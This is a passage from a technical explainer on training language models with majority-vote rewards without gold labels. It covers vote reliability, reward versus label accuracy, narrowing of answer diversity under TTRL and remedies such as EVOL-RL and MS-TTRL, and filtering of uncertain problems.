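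The exact probabilities come from the binomial formula behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives for a two-option vote. The chance that an odd number $m$ of independent voters picks the correct option is

$$\sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\rho^k(1-\rho)^{m-k}.$$

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each is right more than half the time. Independence is doubtful for people who read the same newspapers, but it holds for rollouts sampled separately from a fixed model on the same prompt. The second assumption can fail for these rollouts.

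The table compares two problems, one that the model gets right with probability 0.6 and one that it gets right with probability 0.4. The last column is the upper bound on $V_m$, which is the same for both.

| Rollouts | Wrong label if ρ = 0.6 | Wrong label if ρ = 0.4 | Bound on $V_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 68.3% | 90.5% |
| 17 | 19.9% | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| 33 | 12.1% | 87.9% | 51.7% |
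| 65 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 27.3% |

A majority vote over 33 rollouts is wrong about 12% of the time on the first problem and about 88% of the time on the second, and nearly doubling the number of rollouts raises the error rate on the second. The bound is loose at these sample sizes. It guarantees only that a 33-rollout vote misses the most probable answer less than 52% of the time, while the actual rate is about 12%.

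The votes alone can't distinguish these two problems. A 21–12 vote for the correct answer on the first is exactly as likely as a 21–12 vote for the wrong answer on the second, and the same holds for every other split, however many rollouts the model writes. This is why Wang, Wang and colleagues say that population-majority bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

How well a high vote share predicts correctness therefore depends on the mix of problems. Suppose 90% of the problems in a dataset have ρ = 0.6 and the rest have ρ = 0.4. A 17–16 majority is then right 58% of the time and a 21–12 majority 88% of the time, so accuracy rises with agreement. If only 30% of the problems have ρ = 0.6, a 17–16 majority is right 46% of the time and a 21–12 majority only 31%. Accuracy now falls with agreement, because a larger majority more reliably identifies the model's most likely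 answer, which is usually wrong in this dataset.

The example simplifies real problems into two kinds, but it shows how vote share could work well on GSM8K and poorly on GPQA Diamond. It doesn't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer, and Bahuguna leaves agreement's failure on GPQA as an open problem.

Bahuguna's other measurements show both effects in the table on real questions. For each GPQA question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-rollout vote with that of a single rollout. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a lot on some of the other questions. A few gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points, while the largest loss was 47 points.

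With more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be more probable than every rival. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) derives a bound for this case. If the correct answer has probability $p_1$ and some wrong answer has a higher probability $p_k$, the chance that a vote of $N$ rollouts picks the correct answer is at most

$$e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}.$$

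In the earlier example of a correct answer at 20% and a wrong one at 60%, the bound is 18% with 16 rollouts and about 0.1% with 64. As in the two-answer case, more votes make a correct label less likely when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

A low vote share is therefore a useful but inexact warning of sampling noise. If the leading answer is barely ahead, another set of rollouts could easily produce a different label, but an answer with 17% of the votes can still be a stable winner if every rival has 2%. Wang, Wang and colleagues use vote share only as a sign of stability, and their training method, PC-Dr.DPO, makes more cautious updates when the share is low. A high vote share suggests that another round of sampling would produce the same label, but the model could still be making the same mistake each time.

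Ma and Zhang's results fit this reading. They drew eight more rollouts from the same model and replaced the majority answer if at least five agreed on a different one, which rarely happened. The new rollouts usually confirmed the first vote, and when the first vote was wrong, they most often failed to agree on any answer. When Ma and Zhang required seven of the eight to agree, no label changed.

### Can the rewards be right when the label is wrong?

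TTRL trains on hard problems without a filter, so many of its labels are wrong. Zuo and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the rewards are correct more often than the labels. Label accuracy is the fraction of problems whose majority answer matches the gold label. Reward accuracy is the fraction of rollouts that receive the same reward the gold label would give them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy started at 37% and reward accuracy at 92%. During training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

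Most rewards can be right even when the majority-voted label is wrong, an effect called a "lucky hit". A wrong rollout should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever its answer differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Suppose a model writes 64 rollouts for a problem. Eight give the same wrong answer, which becomes the label, four give the correct answer, and the other 52 are spread over many other wrong answers. Those 52 correctly get 0, so 52 of the 64 rewards (81%) match the gold reward.

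When the label is correct, every reward is correct. When it is wrong, the errors are the rollouts that gave the majority answer and those that gave the correct one. If their shares are $s$ and $c$, the reward accuracy on that problem is

$$1 - s - c.$$

When the majority answer is wrong, rewards are more accurate if fewer rollouts give that answer and few are correct. Zuo and colleagues note that a weaker model may therefore get more accurate rewards. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap between label and reward accuracy for a related method, which gives the model its rewards as messages. On AIME 2024, its majority answers were right 16.56% of the time and its rewards 71.71% of the time.

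The arithmetic is correct, but reward accuracy is a poor measure of what the model can learn from the rewards. In the example with 64 rollouts, giving every rollout a reward of 0 would match the gold reward 60 times, or 94% of the time. That is higher than the majority vote's 81%, but the model would learn nothing because every advantage would be zero. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 12.9% of the problems on an average attempt. If the training rollouts were right at a similar rate, all-zero rewards would have been about 87% accurate, compared with 92% for the majority vote.

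These figures are the advantages that GRPO, the algorithm TTRL trains with, assigns to the same 64 rollouts. They show how the rewards affect each group of rollouts.

| Rollouts | Advantage from the majority answer | Advantage from the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 with the wrong majority answer | +2.65 | −0.26 |
| 4 with the correct answer | −0.38 | +3.87 |
| 52 with scattered wrong answers | −0.38 | −0.26 |

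The lucky hits are real in that training makes the 52 scattered rollouts less likely under either label. But it reinforces only wrong rollouts, and it penalizes the four correct rollouts as heavily as the scattered mistakes.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared TTRL's rewards with the gold labels while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 370 MATH-500 problems. In the last 15 updates, reward accuracy was 94.21%. Of the errors, 82% were wrong rollouts that were rewarded, and the rest were correct rollouts that were not. Majority voting itself causes some of this imbalance. A wrong answer can win the vote only if it has at least as many rollouts as the correct answer, so on every wrongly labelled problem, at least as many rollouts are wrongly rewarded as are wrongly denied a reward.

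Lucky hits also require the wrong answers to differ from one another. Shen and colleagues give an example in which 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Only the last four receive the right reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. On a problem with two possible answers, a wrong label makes every reward wrong. This may partly explain why TTRL gained so little on the four-option questions of GPQA, though the models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge.

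Their audit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 40 AMC problems found that rewards were often wrong even when most rollouts agreed. Over all of training, TTRL rewarded 30,281 of 38,400 rollouts, and 14,571 of the rewarded ones (48%) were wrong. Only 221 correct rollouts went unrewarded. TTRL gave the right reward to 61.48% of rollouts, although the average vote share was about 79%. The model's accuracy on those problems still rose from 12.42% to 49.45%, compared with 88.20% when it was trained with gold rewards.

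## Why do the model's outputs become less varied?

Training rewards the model for agreeing with the majority answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so its rollouts for a problem agree more often over time and the other answers become rare. This accounts for part of the gain in accuracy, because when the majority answer is right, a model that gives it every time scores higher than one that gives it half the time. It can also remove a correct answer that was in the minority.

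### Answers, tokens and methods

Papers on self-training use the words "entropy" and "diversity" for at least three different quantities. Answer entropy, which Memory-of-Thought uses as its filter, measures how widely the final answers spread. For Stefan's bill, with two rollouts at \$108 and one at \$96, it is 0.64 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). An estimate from $N$ rollouts can't exceed $\log N$, so with three rollouts it is at most 1.10 nats, even if the model could give fifty different answers.

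Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is the average of $-\sum p \log p$ over all positions in a rollout, where the sum at each position covers the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the model gives "so" and "therefore" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats, although the choice doesn't affect the answer. Choosing whether to calculate a tip on \$80 or \$90 does affect the answer, but one uncertain token barely changes an average over several hundred. Token entropy can even rise after training has made the model always give the same answer to a problem.

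Variety of reasoning means variety in the methods used to solve a problem. Two of the solutions to Stefan's bill reach \$108 by different methods, but answer entropy doesn't measure that difference. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, measure it with embeddings, which turn each solution's text into a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar two solutions are. To check the measure, they showed pairs of solutions to 60 AIME problems to another language model and asked whether both took the same approach. The model's answers matched the measure on 77% of the pairs that the measure rated as similar and 91% of those it rated as different, so the measure is usable but rough.

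### How rewarding the leader narrows the answers

An idealised training update is enough to produce the narrowing. If answer $a$ has probability $p(a)$ and earns a reward of $r(a)$, its new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

This formula is the exact solution to a common training objective: maximizing the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that developed LMSI) gives the solution for whole responses. If the reward depends only on the final answer, adding up the probabilities of the responses that reach each answer gives the formula above.

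Under the majority reward, the leading answer gets 1 and all others get 0. The update therefore multiplies the leader's probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others as they were, and rescales everything to add up to 1. After $t$ rounds, a leader that started with probability $s_0$ has a probability $s_t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = e^{t/\beta}\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the first round, the leading answer's 0.5 becomes 1.36 and the total becomes 1.86, so its new share is 1.36/1.86, or 73%. The last column of the table assumes that the second answer is correct.

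| Round | Leader | Second answer | Third answer | Answer entropy (nats) | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 0.76 | 94.0% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 0.45 | 69.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.22 | 37.0% |

Pass@16 falls slowly at first because 16 attempts will nearly always include a correct answer that has a 16% chance on each attempt. It drops quickly once that chance is down to a few percent, so someone who checked pass@16 after the first round could easily miss that the correct answer was becoming rarer. If the most common answer is correct instead, the same three rounds raise pass@1 from 50% to 95%, and pass@16 stays at nearly 100%.

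The example assumes that each round penalizes movement away from the latest model. If every round penalized movement away from the original model instead, the leading answer would stop at 73%. Zhou and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of only 0.001 in their own TTRL runs, which would do little to limit the leading answer. However, real training takes many small steps and may not reach the optimum.

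The formula also treats each problem separately, so a second-placed answer can never overtake the leader. Real models do correct some of their wrong majorities, because they use the same parameters for every problem and training on one changes the answers to others. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyse this interaction in *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training*, using a much simpler system, a classifier that separates two clusters of points and trains on its own labels. Its average entropy falls as the dividing line turns towards the best position, but entropy rises for some points, and a few that were labelled correctly can end up on the wrong side. Their proof covers only this classifier, so it illustrates what might happen in a language model but doesn't establish it.

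The formula also predicts no loss of variety in reasoning. It multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the leading answer by the same factor, so the relative frequencies of those solutions stay the same. Ordinary policy-gradient steps preserve these frequencies less well. In the simplest case, where each solution has its own adjustable score, a successful solution's score rises in proportion to how often the model writes it, so the more common of two successful methods becomes even more common relative to the other.

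### Narrowing as the source of the improvement

Huang, Block and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for any training that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of. They begin by asking why a model should become more accurate by training on its own outputs, which give it no new information.

One proposed explanation is that the model already has the information, but in a form that is hard to use. It is easy to calculate the probability the model assigns to a given solution, but finding the most probable solution can take an infeasible amount of computation. Sampling many solutions and picking the one the model is most certain of approximates that search, and training on those picks lets the model produce similar solutions in one attempt. Under this explanation, the model improves by producing a narrower range of solutions. This only works if the solutions it is more certain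 of tend to be better, which is treated as a question for experiments.

Their own experiments mostly support a link between certainty and correctness. They measured certainty by the log-probability of the whole solution, and found that Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, gave noticeably higher probabilities to correct solutions on MATH than to incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding. But Wang and colleagues had found no such link in PaLM-540B when they tried to weight its votes by probability, so it seems to depend on the model.

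The theorems in the sharpening paper are about log-probability and don't carry over directly to the majority vote. With $r = \log p$, the update formula becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p^{\,1+1/\beta},$$

which for $\beta = 1$ squares each probability. Treating the three answers in the example as single responses, 50%, 30% and 20% would become 66%, 24% and 11%. The majority reward gives 73%, 16% and 11%. A close second place is worth something under log-probability and nothing under the vote, which makes the vote harsher on split-vote problems, where the correct answer may be a close second.

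### Evidence from trained models

An early sign of narrowing came from LMSI. Before training, the standard temperature for sampling PaLM's votes was 0.7. After training, Huang and colleagues tried 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 on GSM8K and DROP, and 1.2 was the most accurate on both. They believe training had reduced the entropy of the outputs, so the model needed a higher temperature to produce useful disagreement, but they report no measurement of this.

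Some arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling. If training had raised all the token probabilities to the power 1.7, sampling at 1.2 would give about the same spread as sampling at 0.7 did before training. The best temperature for voting also depends on the model's accuracy, so its shift from 0.7 to 1.2 can't be used to measure entropy.

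The LMSI paper also reports that a vote over five rollouts from the narrower, trained model was more accurate on GSM8K than a vote over 32 from the original. The sharpening account predicts this saving in computation.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by running TTRL on Qwen3-4B-Base with three different sets of training problems and testing each resulting model with 32 rollouts per problem. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent.

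| Tested on | Base model | Trained on the MATH training set | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 47.6 / 72.0 | 43.6 / 65.8 |

After training on AIME 2024, the model scored 16.7% on the same 30 problems with either one attempt or 16. The two scores can match only if the model solved five problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25. The base model had solved about ten of the 30 at least once in 16 attempts.

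Training on AIME 2024 also lowered pass@16 on problems the model had not seen, from 30.0% to 18.5% on AIME 2025. With the other two training sets, pass@16 on AIME 2025 barely changed. Those sets are far larger and easier, so the comparison can't show which difference prevented a similar drop.

Pass@16 on the science benchmark GPQA also fell, from 85.6% to 73.5%, after training on AIME 2024. This drop is harder to interpret because GPQA questions have four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 99% of the time, so the lower pass@16 may partly mean that the model guesses less.

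Narrowing doesn't always lower pass@16. When Zhou and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH training set, pass@16 rose from 30.8% to 35.9% on AIME 2025, although it fell on AMC. When the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base was trained on the AIME 2024 problems, its pass@16 on them rose from 80.8% to 86.2%. That run lasted only 30 steps, which may have been too short for the losses to appear. In the idealised example, pass@16 falls only on problems where the leading answer is wrong, and a stronger model has fewer of these.

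During training, token entropy and solution length both fell sharply at first and then stayed low. Zhou and colleagues also measured how many of the problems with a wrong majority answer had at least one correct rollout. On MATH-500, this share fell from 46.6% at the start to 34.4% after 180 steps. Some of that fall could come from a change in which problems are counted, without any particular problem losing its correct answers. As the model corrects its majority answer on easier problems, they leave the count, and the harder ones that remain are less likely to have a correct rollout.

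### Rewarding solutions that differ

Zhou and colleagues designed a method called EVOL-RL to stop the narrowing. It keeps the majority answer as the label but gives extra reward to solutions with unusual reasoning. They describe this as evolution, with the vote as selection and the extra reward as a source of variation.

The program sorts the rollouts for a problem into those that gave the majority answer and those that gave another. For each rollout $i$, it computes the average similarity $\bar{s}_i$ to the others in the same group and the highest similarity $m_i$ to any other rollout. The novelty score is

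$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_i + m_i\right).$$

The average lowers the score of a solution that follows its group's usual method, and the maximum lowers the score of a near-copy. The program then rescales the scores within each group so that they run from 0 to 1, and writes $\tilde{u}_i$ for the result. The reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if there is no readable numerical answer.} \end{cases}$$

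A majority rollout always earns at least 0.5 and any other rollout at most −0.5, so novelty can't outweigh the vote.

EVOL-RL differs most from TTRL on unanimous problems. Suppose three rollouts give the same answer and have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The model would learn nothing from them under TTRL. EVOL-RL gives them rewards of 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and +1.34. The most unusual solution becomes more likely and the other two less likely, even though all three have the majority answer, so training pushes the model away from always writing the same solution.

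The reward protects a correct minority answer much less. If only one rollout disagrees with the majority, the rescaling has nothing to compare it with and sets its novelty to 0, which gives it a reward of −1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the model will overturn a wrong majority.

EVOL-RL supports its novelty reward with two other changes. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion in one update, a limit called clipping. EVOL-RL raises the upper limit to 28%, so a token with a 1% chance can rise to 1.28%, compared with 1.2% under a limit of 20%. This lets the probability of rare but successful choices grow a little faster. EVOL-RL also adds a term to the training loss that rewards token entropy directly, with a weight of 0.003.

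After training on AIME 2024, EVOL-RL reached 17.1% pass@1 and 42.0% pass@16 on AIME 2025. TTRL scored 4.6% and 18.5%, and the base model scored 5.5% and 30.0%. The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for EVOL-RL, 16.4% and 37.9%. EVOL-RL's pass@16 also ended near 40% with the other two training sets. Its improvement over TTRL was smallest in the 35-billion-parameter model, at 3.5 points on AIME 2025 and 2.2 on AIME 2024.

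Under both methods, the model's entropy fell and its solutions got shorter in the early steps, but both measures recovered only under EVOL-RL. Between steps 40 and 105 on MATH-500, the average solution grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens under EVOL-RL and shrank from 524 to 488 under TTRL. Over the same steps, among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct rollout rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL and fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL. The majority answers on AIME 2025 also kept improving under EVOL-RL after they had levelled off under TTRL, which matters because later labels come from those votes.

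The model may be finding more correct answers because its solutions are more than three times as long, with variety as a by-product. The experiments don't separate the effects of length and variety. Zhou and colleagues did find some evidence of new methods, which they call exploratory. A judge model compared pairs of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems and found different approaches in 11.1% of pairs from the base model and 22.2% after EVOL-RL training. There were only 25 pairs from the base model and 51 from the trained one.

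The novelty reward also accounts for only part of the gain. With MATH-500 as the training set, removing it cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, about the level of plain TTRL. But when the model trained on AIME 2024, removing the entropy term or the clipping change hurt several measures more than removing the novelty reward did.

### Problems with several correct answers

On most mathematics problems, every correct method leads to the same answer, so a model can lose answer entropy without losing any correct answers. Other problems have several correct answers. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies one in which the model sees a 3×3 grid from above and has to describe a structure of stacked blocks that fits the view. Each filled square could be one, two or three blocks high, so a view with three filled squares has 27 correct answers.

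TTRL picks the most common answer and penalises the rest. After training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a valid structure 99.87% of the time, but it recovered only 9.07% of the valid structures when given 27 attempts per problem. Qwen3-8B had the same recovery rate because it too had settled on one structure for each view. Accuracy alone would not reveal this loss of variety, because both models were almost perfectly accurate.

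Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, settled on wrong structures instead. Its accuracy after TTRL was 10.34% (three of the 29 test problems).

Zhang and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the frequency conflict. TTRL treats a rare answer as probably wrong, while a method meant to preserve variety has to encourage it, and vote counts can't show whether a particular rare answer is a mistake or a correct answer that the model seldom gives. Accepting more answers as correct doesn't help. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the two most common answers, with a bonus for rarity, accuracy on the block problem fell from 99.87% to 22.10%.

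MS-TTRL judges correctness by having the model check each distinct answer eight times, instead of by counting votes. In each check, the model works backwards from the answer and tests whether it fits the conditions of the problem. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong. An answer that passes five or six earns a reward equal to the fraction of checks it passed, and the model checks it again when the problem comes up again. The program stores settled verdicts, which avoided about 76% of the checks.

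Rare answers that pass earn more. If $n$ of the eight rollouts gave an accepted answer, each of them gets

$$r = 0.9 + 0.1 \times \frac{8}{n}.$$

An answer receives a reward of 1.7 if it appears once and 1.0 if all eight rollouts share it. Without this bonus for rare answers, recovery on the block problem was 10.35%, barely above TTRL's. With it, recovery rose to 28.39% for Qwen3-1.7B and 57.13% for Qwen3-8B, and accuracy stayed near 99%. Across four tasks, MS-TTRL's recovery rate averaged 19 points higher than that of the better of two label-free baselines.

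One of those baselines, TTRL-CoCoV, encourages varied reasoning but still takes its label from the majority vote. On the block problem with Qwen3-1.7B, it recovered 9.07% of the structures, the same as TTRL, so encouraging varied reasoning did not make the answers more varied. EVOL-RL would probably have the same weakness on such problems, since it rewards every majority answer more than any other answer.

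MS-TTRL works best where answers are easy to check. The same model solves the problems and checks the answers, so a misunderstanding could affect both steps. MS-TTRL also doesn't fully prevent outputs from becoming less varied. On problems that ask for a number with some property, such as a prime in a given interval, it recovered 44.3% of the valid answers, compared with TTRL's 34.4%, but the untrained model recovered more than either.

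### When is narrowing worth having?

Whether the loss of variety matters depends on how the outputs are used. Someone who reads only one answer benefits from a model that reliably gives its best answer, if that answer is right. Voting also takes less compute with fewer rollouts, as with LMSI. A programmer who can run tests on 16 candidate solutions is worse off if the model no longer produces the only correct one. Without a way to check the answers, a high pass@16 is of little direct use, because nobody can tell which of the 16 is correct. Variety may still matter for further training, since a correct answer that the model no longer writes can't win a later vote.

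Training with gold labels also makes the answers less varied. Suppose the second answer in the earlier example is correct and earns the reward. Its probability rises from 30% to 54%, 76% and 90% over three rounds, while answer entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.40 nats. The rollouts end up almost as uniform as under the majority reward, but pass@16 stays near 100%. The damage in the majority-vote version comes from converging on the wrong answer.

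Pass@k can fall even when a model trains on gold labels. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training with gold rewards raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger $k$, possibly because the model concentrated on a few successful methods. To test whether their additions would also help with gold rewards, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH with and without the novelty reward, the higher clipping limit and the entropy term. The additions raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025, and pass@1 by 8.5 and 7.1, so training on correct labels had evidently left room for useful variety.

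## What is lost and what is gained when uncertain problems are dropped?

A hard filter removes any problem whose rollouts disagree, whatever the reason. Votes can split for at least five reasons, but only ambiguous or faulty problems are clearly worth removing.

### Why votes split

Some votes split because the problem is hard. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong rollouts can give almost any number in that range. Suppose 5 of 32 rollouts reach the correct answer and no wrong answer gets more than two votes. The vote share is only 16%, but the label is right and the problem is worth keeping. If none of the 32 rollouts is correct, the label must be wrong.

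On other problems, rollouts split between two methods. For example, to find the chance of rolling at least one six in two rolls of a die, some rollouts may subtract the chance of no six, 25/36, from 1 and get 11/36, while others add 1/6 twice and get 1/3. A model that splits this way can already use the right method but doesn't do so reliably, so it has a lot to gain from training on this problem if the label is right.

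A problem's wording may also allow two readings. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the example of computing the covariance of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 5). The population formula divides by 4 and gives 1.25, while the sample formula divides by 3 and gives 1.67. Whichever answer wins the vote, training penalises good solutions that reached the other answer, so this problem should be dropped unless someone can reword it.

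A faulty problem has no correct answer. Another example from *The Illusion of Robustness* asks how far a car travels if it accelerates uniformly from rest, but gives neither the acceleration nor the time. A rollout can reach a number only by inventing the missing values, so this problem should be dropped too.

Finally, a half-vote filter can drop a problem because rollouts write the same answer in different notations, as described earlier. If seven of 16 rollouts end in 1/2, six in 0.5 and three in 1/4, a naive count gives the top answer 44% of the vote and the filter removes the problem, although the true share is 81%. A better parser would fix this. The pseudocode that Zuo and colleagues published for TTRL counts the extracted answers as they stand, so it would separate 1/2 from 0.5 unless the extraction step converts them to a common form.

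The vote share can't distinguish these cases. The die problem and the covariance problem could both split 16–16, and only reading the questions would show that one has a single correct answer and the other has two. Reading them takes expertise. *The Illusion of Robustness* used a language model to flag ill-formed questions, on the grounds that ordinary annotators are unreliable on questions that need specialist knowledge.

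No published study appears to have counted how many split-vote mathematics problems fall under each cause. In *R-Zero*, Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025) train a model on questions it writes itself. They say that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed, but they give no count.

The nearest evidence comes from studies that check benchmark questions for flaws. For *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option questions in higher mathematics, the researchers compared several language models' answers to find suspect questions, which experts then reviewed. They note that a high error rate alone doesn't separate hard questions from flawed ones. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports that human annotators agreed less when the two best answers were close in plausibility. Both results concern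 disagreement between different models or people, but repeated rollouts from one model may split for other reasons.

### What a filter does to 100 problems

This example uses an invented set of 100 problems, of which 40 are easy, 30 are medium and 30 are hard. The filter keeps only problems with a vote share of at least 0.5. Each cell gives the number of problems before and after filtering.

| Difficulty | Problems | Majority answer correct | Correct answer only in the minority | No correct rollout |
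|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 → 38 | 38 → 37 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Medium | 30 → 16 | 18 → 12 | 9 → 3 | 3 → 1 |
| Hard | 30 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 12 → 1 | 12 → 2 |
| Total | 100 → 60 | 62 → 52 | 23 → 5 | 15 → 3 |

Dropping uncertain problems raises label accuracy from 62% to 87%, since 52 of the remaining 60 labels are correct. It also raises the share of easy problems from 40% to 63% and lowers the share of hard ones from 30% to 10%. Of the 23 problems where a minority answer was correct, only five remain.

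Dropping the other 18 problems has a benefit, because the majority reward would have penalised the correct answer on each of them. It is a loss only compared with a method that could recognise the correct minority answer.

The filter removes 30 wrong labels, along with ten problems whose labels are correct, nine of them medium or hard. That looks worthwhile, but it depends on vote share tracking correctness. On Bahuguna's GPQA questions, vote share barely tracked correctness for Qwen2.5-7B, and a half-vote filter would have raised label accuracy by only one point.

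*MILES* (2026) describes a method that stores instructions for a model and learns which ones to use. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, majority answers from the high-confidence samples were more accurate than majority answers over the full set on every benchmark. But removing the stored instructions that came from confident wrong answers slightly lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, probably because the remaining instructions covered less.

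### Training on the easiest third

SRT provides the strongest experimental case for dropping problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on all of DAPO, a large set of mostly competition problems, its accuracy improved and then collapsed. SRT suggests that difficult problems may have hastened the collapse, because a model can learn to agree with itself on them more easily than it can learn to solve them.

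In one test of dropping uncertain problems, the untrained model wrote 32 rollouts for each problem in DAPO, and the problems were ranked by vote share. SRT then trained on the top third, about 5,800 problems, for three full passes. Accuracy on the held-out tests did not collapse, and it reached about the level of a model trained with gold rewards on all of DAPO, even though SRT used no gold labels and only a third of the problems.

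The team also ranked the problems by the fraction of correct rollouts, which does need gold labels, and again saw no collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also didn't collapse when it trained on the easy problems chosen with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on one way of ranking or one model.

Training may have been stable partly because the model had little left to learn. In the run that used the gold-label ranking, the average reward, which is also the average vote share, quickly came close to 1, then settled around 0.9. SRT's total upward push on a problem is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the vote share on that problem. This is 0.25 when half the rollouts agree and 0.09 when 90% do, so at an average share of 0.9, the average push is at most 36% of its maximum. The SRT team suggest that this weak signal is probably why the model didn't collapse within the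 same computing budget, and acknowledge that it still might with longer training.

The experiment doesn't show how training affected performance on the roughly 11,600 problems that the filter removed. DAPO has gold labels, so the team could have tested the model on those problems before and after training. The gains on AIME, a hard held-out test, are some evidence that skills learned on easier problems carry over to harder ones. But average accuracy can rise even if the model stops producing correct answers that were already rare. Comparing pass@k on the removed problems before and after training would show whether that happened.

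The comparison also lacks a control trained on a random third of the problems. Keeping the easiest third changes the number of problems as well as their difficulty, and three passes over a third take about as many training steps as one pass over the full set. Training on a random third for the same three passes would show how much of the benefit comes from repetition. Training on the easiest third with gold rewards would show how much the remaining wrong labels hurt performance.

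### Keeping the middle instead

R-Zero discards problems at both ends of the range. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. For each question, the Solver writes ten rollouts, and the majority answer becomes the label. If $\hat{p}$ is the vote share, the Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

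minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before that penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten rollouts agree, 0.6 if seven do and 0 if all ten do. The Challenger therefore learns to write questions on which the Solver is divided.

After this training, the Challenger writes 8,000 candidate questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues keep those for which three to seven of the Solver's ten rollouts give the majority answer. The Solver then trains on them with the same reward as TTRL, and the cycle repeats. Selecting the easiest third of problems, as SRT does, favours the near-unanimous ones that R-Zero discards. ScPO's half-vote rule would reject the questions R-Zero keeps with only three or four votes for the majority answer.

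The argument for the middle comes from a bound on how much the Solver could still learn:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \ge \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{2\beta^2}.$$

The left side measures how far the Solver $S$ is from the best possible policy $S^*$, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how much randomness the training encourages. The right side is largest when $\hat{p}$ is one half and zero when all rollouts agree, so a unanimous problem has no guaranteed room for improvement.

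With majority labels, however, $\hat{p}$ measures agreement with the label rather than correctness, and the "best" policy is the one that always gives the majority answer. The bound still shows where training can change the Solver most, but if the label is wrong, that change would be toward a wrong answer.

The middle band also includes some bad questions. If an ambiguous question splits the Solver's answers 5–5 between two readings, the Challenger gets the highest possible reward and the filter keeps the question. The lower bound of three votes removes only questions with very scattered answers.

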